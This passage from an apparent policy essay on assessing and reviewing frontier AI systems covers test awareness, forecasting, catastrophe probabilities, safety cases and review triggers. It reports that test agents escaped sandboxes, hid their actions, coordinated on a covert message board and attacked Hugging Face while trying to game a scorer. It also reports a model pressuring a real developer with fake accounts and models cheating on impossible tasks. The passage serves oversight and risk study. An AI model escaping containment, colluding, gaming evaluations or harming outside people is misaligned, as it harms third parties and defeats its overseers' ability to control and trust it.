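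A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly undermines the prediction step, because test results become an unreliable guide to how the model will behave for users. It also makes it harder to judge whether mitigation has worked. If a company trains a model to behave better and the model then does well in tests, the training may have worked, or the model may have become better at spotting tests. Monitoring models in real use would help, but AISI has found that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

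### Mistaking real people for a test

The opposite error can be more dangerous. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was normal for such tests at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

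In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people, which suggests that it was not simply making an honest mistake. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore want testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought nobody real was involved.

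According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Both organisations have expertise and unusually good access, yet they could not settle whether the problem had been fixed.

A developer's count of past incidents is also a lower bound until someone searches for more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed some records, and the fourth case, from January, turned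 up only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of 2026 happened in the summer, while OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to assess how dangerous its models were. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards so the results would reflect their full ability, and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain them. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service.

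The general danger was already known. In May, METR had published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done.

That same month, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another notes on the shared service, and some agents got onto the internet. An internal team noticed both, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know how significant the notes were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. The security team repaired it, and testing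 resumed on 7 July.

The agents had built a new message board within a day or so. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached private data and took control of some of the company's servers.

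The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many agents already had the answers they needed but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

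Even afterwards, it was hard to establish why the agents had acted as they did. OpenAI (2026), in its first account on 21 July, described them as looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to more than a thousand full records, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If investigators need weeks and complete records to explain behaviour like this, an assessor is unlikely to predict it.

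Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different intrusion, inside its own systems. Staff investigating that alert found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced. The two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Platformer notes that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it later did.

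The incident shows two problems with scoping. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so an assessment due at release would not have covered it. Its size would not have singled it out either, because it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent and to collaborate, and these traits mattered more than scale.

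Assessing agents individually was also a mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. A test of one agent can't reveal this, and testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs, even before counting larger groups.

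Still, the attack was partly foreseeable. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that probing of its systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The review used monitors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so the signs would have been harder to see at the time. But staff had noticed some of them in May and June, and OpenAI concedes that early signals could have triggered a faster response. Much of the failure was in follow-up, since the tests continued after staff had seen warnings.

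### Forecasts that were too low

An assessment may also need to predict what models in general will soon be able to do. For example, a company might judge a safeguard good enough because it expects that no model will be able to defeat it for several years. Experts have recently been poor at this kind of prediction, mostly because they underestimated how quickly models would improve.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Although he was more optimistic than most, models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by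 the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year before then.

AI researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

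Todd blames part of his error on how he read the scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a new test looks trivial, but it is a doubling, and another doubling from 10 per cent would lead to 20, not 12. He had also assumed that the faster progress that began in 2024 might slow again.

These misses are not fully independent. If progress speeds up once, every forecast based on the old speed will be too low, so a dozen wrong forecasts may reflect a single unexpected change. Eighteen months is also a short period, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and they predicted these effects better than they predicted what models could do. That is only mildly reassuring, because impact assessments mostly concern rare harms that would hardly show up in economic statistics.

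### What can be predicted

Some trends are steady enough to plan around. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete with a given reliability. In 2025 it found that this length, at 50 per cent reliability, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)); if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold. At either rate, tests of what an agent can do in an hour would soon be too easy. Todd predicted that models would manage six-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and this seems on track. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives trends measured across more than 30 systems over two years.

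AI may improve the forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An assessment has to answer questions of this kind, such as how much more likely a given harm becomes if the company releases the model.

Assessors can also often foresee the type of harm without knowing its details, much as environmental assessors usually list the right impacts but misjudge their size. After METR's report in May, anyone assessing OpenAI's tests could have predicted that some agents would try to leave their sandboxes. Impossible tasks were also a known hazard. AISI describes a test it had accidentally made unsolvable, in which the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off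 a security alert.

The most useful predictions may come from limits on what a model can reach. If a model has read-only access to a database, it can't delete the contents, whatever its tendencies. A developer can then spend less effort predicting the model's behaviour and more on testing whether the barrier holds, which engineers know better how to do. OpenAI's barrier failed because its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, and the company now advises against relying on any single control. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, with monitoring while tests run and tighter limits on internet access.

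Simple limits can help even after a barrier fails. The attack on Hugging Face had slowed by the morning of 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the company's agents. This was partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. A cap on how long agents run, or on how many run at once, limits the damage they can do even if nobody predicts what they will try.

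## Can an assessment put a number on a small chance of catastrophe?

Limiting what a system can reach makes prediction less important, but whether to build or release it may still depend on how likely a disaster is. The old worst-case rule required American agencies to indicate that probability. Estimating it is hard if the disaster has never happened, as physicists found when they considered whether their experiments could destroy the world.

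### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the atomic bomb, worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more energy and heat more nitrogen, until the reaction had spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Physicists soon concluded that this wouldn't happen, and the first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

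Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning a year later in a secret report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the air. They compared these rates of gain and loss at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses were still always greater than the gains. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the margin was smaller at very high temperatures, which became a concern as bombs grew. Experiments begun in the 1950s then showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

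LA-602 doesn't give a probability. Teller and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called for further work. The famous number came later, in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. Through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists. Bethe thought the figure far too high and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

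The physics was right, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. He compares their calculation with a later, mistaken one for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. It exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the 1942 group.

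### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start a particle collider called RHIC. Some people feared that its collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into the same kind of matter as itself. Two groups of physicists replied that theory made this extremely unlikely and that similar collisions had already occurred in nature. For example, cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

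One group used observations of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of RHIC causing a catastrophe in its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader called the multiplication "absurd". Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths is a standard way to compare risks, but the 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, and the true risk could have been zero. Kent accepted this, but argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead knowing that the true risk was that high.

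The physicists also misread their own results. The group that studied exploding stars wrote that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but a bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 100 per cent over that time, so it couldn't rule out anything. The other group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed such remarks and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. By then the government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the original paper, and Kent knew of no attempt to get new approval.

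To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit would be around 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, or 1 in 10²² if future generations were counted. Few arguments could show that a risk is that small, and Kent concedes that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit. More practically, he proposed agreeing on the limit well before the experiment and involving experts with no stake in the result.

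Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. They fixed the argument using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The new bound was more reassuring than the original, but until then RHIC had been running on a flawed argument.

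### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much such flaws matter. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

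Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a lower calculated probability would barely change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Using that number in the formula instead of one in a billion would still give a total of about one in a million.

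A second, independent argument helps much more. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. When critics worried that the LHC might create tiny black holes, its reviewers gave three arguments that it was safe. The first was that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If that was wrong too, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, although a mistake in basic physics could affect them all.

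The formula doesn't supply the chance that an argument is flawed or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues looked for rough evidence on how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The RHIC analysis of exploding stars had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

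Nobody has comparable evidence for how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. It may still be zero, because the feared mechanism may not exist. The "one in a million" in the example is therefore as invented as the numbers used to calculate it. Both colliders have run safely since then, but that doesn't settle the matter, because they would probably have done so even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

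Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. The correction matters only for very small estimates. If an argument gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed barely changes the total. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. For AI, then, the formula is mainly a reason to distrust a developer who claims that the risk is negligible.

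### Borrowing from reactors

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened, by combining the probabilities of smaller failures that have. They start with an event such as a broken cooling pipe and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in damage to the reactor core, and add the results.

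Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the main pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, the plant has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of losing its cooling this way. But if a fire or flood disables both pumps in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, the risk is about 11 times as high. The Browns Ferry fire showed that such shared causes are a danger in practice.

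Plants have used thousands of similar pumps and valves and kept records of how often they fail, so engineers can estimate many of these numbers. Engineers can then compare the total with a limit. According to Behrens and Özcan, American regulators look for a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version of the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each perhaps covering a factor of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

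The bands convey uncertainty better than precise figures do, but errors build up when assessors multiply probabilities. If a path has three steps and each probability could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

AI also lacks the failure records that make the method work for reactors. Engineers can't divide a model into standard parts and look up how often each one fails. The model's behaviour may change with further training, so even a good record of an earlier version may not apply to the current one. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find ways to fail that its assessors left off the diagram.

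Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from its sandbox and monitors have a 1 in 100 chance of missing the escape. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an undetected escape. Before the attack on Hugging Face, 1,200 agents used the message board. If that many agents each tried once, the chance of at least one undetected escape would be about 1.2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but one agent can tell the others about a weakness, and an agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at avoiding monitors. An agent could also wait to escape until the monitors are down, whereas a mechanical part such as a pump can't time its failure to match a fault in its backup.

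AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) therefore suggests borrowing from cybersecurity, where analysts assess the attacker and the defences separately. This approach suits misuse better, though an assessor still has to guess how many attackers there will be and how skilled they are. The nuclear method remains useful for finding the weakest barrier, even when nobody should trust its estimate of the total risk.

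### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark, who had helped to find the gap in the RHIC argument, told The Guardian that AI companies "have to calculate the percentage" chance that they would lose control of a superintelligent system (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, named this probability the Compton constant. His own estimate of it was 90 per cent. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

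The name is unfortunate because Compton's number seems not to have come from any calculation. Retellings of the number also differ by a factor of 90. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000, and The Guardian gives it as one in three million.

Engels and colleagues had AI models of different abilities compete in simple games, with one trying to catch or outwit the other, and used the results to estimate how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one. They present this as a first step and acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight. They also report that experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

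A single percentage can also leave out how often people take the risk. If each new generation of AI carried a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of keeping control through n generations would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to half after about 69 generations, or 17 years if a new one arrives every three months. Companies would need to say whether their figure covered one model, one year or the whole future.

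Rough numbers are still worth having, because a decision-maker who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either. But a rough estimate is better evidence of danger than of safety. Someone who gave Tegmark's argument only a one in ten chance of being sound would have to put the risk at 9 per cent or more (0.1 × 0.9). To believe a company's estimate of one in a billion, they would need to be almost certain that the company had made no mistake.

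### Safety cases

LA-602 was convincing because it explained why the air wouldn't burn, with no need for a probability. A safety case has a similar form. It makes a specific claim, gives an argument and evidence for it, and lists the remaining doubts. Suppose an AI company wants its own staff to use a new coding agent. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During three months of internal use, the agent will not break into another company's systems. |
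| Argument | The agent has no route to the internet. If it finds one, monitors will alert staff, who can stop it before it does serious damage. |
| Evidence | Hired hackers spent four weeks looking for a way out, and the company fixed the two flaws they found. Monitors caught 97 of 100 staged escapes, and staff stopped each of those within ten minutes. |
| Doubts | The agent may find a flaw that the hackers missed. It may hide better than the staged escapes did. Several agents may cooperate. |

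The case still contains numbers, but only for things the company can measure. The company can also use the doubts to decide what to do next. For instance, it could test groups of agents or check whether the barrier and the monitors depend on the same software, in which case one fault could defeat both.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could eventually require a case like this before a large training run starts. The case would cover the abilities and risks the developer expects, the developer's security, and its plans for testing. It would come early enough to change the plan for the run, but much of its evidence would have to be forecasts.

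Safety cases for advanced AI are also largely untried. Researchers have described how a company could argue that its controls would contain a powerful model even if the model tried to defeat them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

A common objection is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

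Ord and colleagues recommend that a rival "red team" make the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, and that the two sides repeatedly criticise each other's work. This seems the best remedy, provided the red team has full access to the system and isn't penalised for winning the argument. It would also help to decide before testing which results would make the company give up its claim.

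Unstated assumptions are harder to deal with. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole assessment can fail if an assumption about the system's behaviour or its safeguards is wrong, and that current assessments often leave their assumptions unstated. A company can list each assumption with an observation that would disprove it, which also helps whoever updates the safety case, but only if someone has noticed the assumption. Tegmark and Bostrom found the unstated assumption in the RHIC argument because the argument was public, so keeping a safety case confidential removes one of the better ways to catch such mistakes.

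### Limits on risk or on capabilities

Regulators can set a firm limit on either the risk a model poses or what it can do. A risk limit might forbid any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a mass killing. A capability limit might forbid the release of a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, unless the developer has strong enough safeguards.

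A risk limit makes clear how much risk the public is being asked to accept, lets people compare AI with reactors, and takes into account safeguards and the number of people who can use a model. But an inspector can't check whether the true risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. A developer whose release depended on the estimate would have a strong reason to choose favourable assumptions, much as nearly every American mine in one study had forecast clean water when approval required it. A limit for each model could also leave the total risk too high. Ten models that each just met the limit could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

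Testers can check a capability limit more directly, although their results show only the least a model can do. But developers often set these limits without saying how much risk the limits allow. According to Behrens and Özcan, Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits, but operators must keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Regulators could require AI developers to justify their safeguards in the same way.

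The most workable rule would probably enforce a capability limit, with its strictness based on a public risk limit. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deadly biological attack made possible by AI, and expects 20 groups to attempt one each year. The models available to them must then give each group no more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. No test can measure that chance directly, but biologists can identify the steps that usually defeat beginners, and testers can check whether beginners complete those steps with the model's help. If they do, the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. The estimate of 20 groups may be badly wrong, but it would be public, and if intelligence agencies later found 200 groups, officials would know that the capability limit was too loose.

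## How often should an AI system be reviewed, and what should trigger a review?

Somebody has to recheck AI models against any limit a regulator sets as the models change. A nuclear plant can go ten years between full reviews, and a pesticide in the United States can go fifteen, because reactors and chemicals change slowly. AI developers alter a model many times and may replace it within months, so the time between reviews has to depend on how fast AI is changing.

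### Calculating the interval

A regulator can start by deciding how much growth in ability it will accept between reviews. If a measure of ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews that are T months apart.

The best-known measure of this kind is the length of task, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. The doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) depends on where the trend starts:

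| Doubling time | Growth between yearly reviews | Six-monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (roughly the trend since 2019) | 3.3 times | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 months (round figure) | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

A regulator that wanted no more than one doubling between reviews would have to hold them every three months, the doubling time on the trend since 2024.

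Reviews also take time to write. If a regulator requires one every six months and each takes a month, the latest published review may describe models as they were seven months ago. On the same trend, the best models' time horizon would have grown about fivefold since then.

### Why the measure is only a rough guide

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and they reveal little about models' abilities in biology or manipulation. They are also becoming less able to measure the best models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In March, METR (2026) noted that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues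 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The growth rate matters more than the exact horizon for choosing a review interval, and it seems to be more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its set of tasks.

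Even a reliable growth rate is hard to convert into risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI gets from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model could also gain the one skill it lacked for helping with a biological weapon while its time horizon barely changed.

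By this calculation, yearly reviews look too far apart on any of METR's recent trends, but the choice between three months and five depends on judgement.

The pace of progress can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Halving the doubling time squares the growth between reviews, so fourfold growth in six months becomes sixteenfold. A law that fixes the review interval in months will therefore get weaker if progress speeds up. Lawmakers could set a maximum interval and let officials shorten it when the measured doubling time falls.

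### Events that should trigger a review

An AI system can change suddenly between scheduled reviews, so a regulator also needs triggers for unscheduled ones. Further training is the most obvious trigger, because it changes the model. New tools or access can matter just as much, since a model that could only write code becomes more dangerous once it can run that code on a company's servers. Wider use is another trigger, because it exposes more people to the model's faults even if the model stays the same. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will happen about once a day if people hold a million conversations a day.

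New research can undermine an assessment even if neither the model nor its use has changed. When the UK's AI Security Institute found that models got much better at simulated network attacks if they could process ten times as many tokens, anyone who had tested a model with the smaller allowance had a reason to test it again.

Incidents should trigger a review even if nobody gets hurt or they happen at another company. In May 2026, about two months before agents attacked Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that some agents in training had got onto the internet. A rule pausing similar work after any such breach until someone had checked the barriers might have prevented the attack, and would at least have spared staff from guessing how serious the breach was.

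A capability limit can trigger a review, but people can disagree about whether a company has reached it. One limit in Anthropic's safety framework concerns AI that speeds up the company's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this limit when its capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the limit. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so it can't establish whether Anthropic has reached the required factor of 2.

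If a company waits until it is certain that the limit has been reached, it will probably act late. It would be safer to start a review as soon as the limit falls within the margin of error, because an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a late one. But if every trigger led to a full assessment, the work would add up, and staff might come to treat reviews as a formality. A trigger can instead lead to a short check of whether the old conclusions still hold, much as an American agency must take a hard look at new information before it decides whether to supplement an impact statement.

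### A year of small updates

Many rules require a new assessment only after a "substantial" change, and a developer can make a long series of changes that each fall short of that. Suppose a company has to reassess a model if an update raises its success rate in simulated break-ins by at least 10 percentage points. In January, the company assesses the model and finds a success rate of 20 per cent. These invented updates follow:

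| Month | Update | Increase in points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | More training on computer code | 6 | 26% |
| April | Access to a web browser | 5 | 31% |
| June | Ten times as much computation per task | 8 | 39% |
| August | Memory that lasts between sessions | 4 | 43% |
| October | Ability to direct copies of itself | 9 | 52% |
| December | Release to 2 million people, up from 2,000 | 0 | 52% |

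None of the updates triggers a reassessment. But by December the model succeeds more than two and a half times as often as it did in the only written assessment, and a thousand times as many people can use it.

The company could avoid most of this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed, instead of with the version just before. The April version is 11 points above January's, so the company would have to reassess it. August's version is 12 points above April's, so it would also need an assessment. October's update still wouldn't trigger one, because it is only 9 points above August's. Neither would December's release, because a test of ability can't detect a change in the number of users. The rule therefore needs a separate trigger for wider use, and a scheduled review to catch changes that fall just below the limits.

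Under FDA guidance, manufacturers should compare a modified medical device with the version the agency last cleared. Anthropic's October 2024 framework combined a similar comparison with a time limit. It called for a full assessment if a model was at least four times as capable as the last model fully assessed, measured by "effective compute", or if six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had built up.

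Computation alone would be a poor measure of how much a system has changed. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed use less than 1 per cent of that computation, so a company could apply dozens of them without reaching the threshold.

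### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

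For example, a company might sell a program that looks for strokes in brain scans. It could plan to retrain the program every three months on scans from more hospitals, test each new version on scans it had kept out of training, and release the version only if it found at least 95 per cent of the strokes. Otherwise, the company would keep using the old version. If the company wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA for review.

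An AI developer could use a similar plan for routine updates to a general-purpose model. The plan might let the developer retrain the model every month as long as its scores on a fixed set of hacking and biology tests stayed below agreed levels. Regulators would then have more time for unusual changes. But a fixed set of tests can reveal only the abilities somebody thought to test. A drop in a stroke program's accuracy shows up quickly because the program has only one task, whereas an update to a general-purpose model may add an ability that none of the tests covers. A plan for AI should probably expire after a few months so that the tests don't go out of date.

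### Safety cases that stay current

A company can also tie the claims in a safety case to data it collects while the system is running. In the invented safety case from the previous section, monitors caught 97 of 100 staged escapes by a coding agent. The company could stage escapes every month and commit to suspending the agent if the monitors caught fewer than 95 in 100, if staff took longer than ten minutes to respond, or if more agents worked together than anyone had tested. Staff would then track a number for each assumption and know in advance what to do if that number got worse.

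Somebody also has to record why the system changed. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* discusses "Reward Reports", in which developers write down what they expect a system to do, assess how it performs in use and log every change. Such a log would help a later reviewer trace a new problem to the update that caused it. But the paper concedes that Reward Reports don't track performance on key measures over time, and suggests adding standard tests that developers run repeatedly. Without those tests, a reviewer could see from the log that a model was updated six times in a year but not how the updates affected its hacking ability.

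### Staged release and expiring permission

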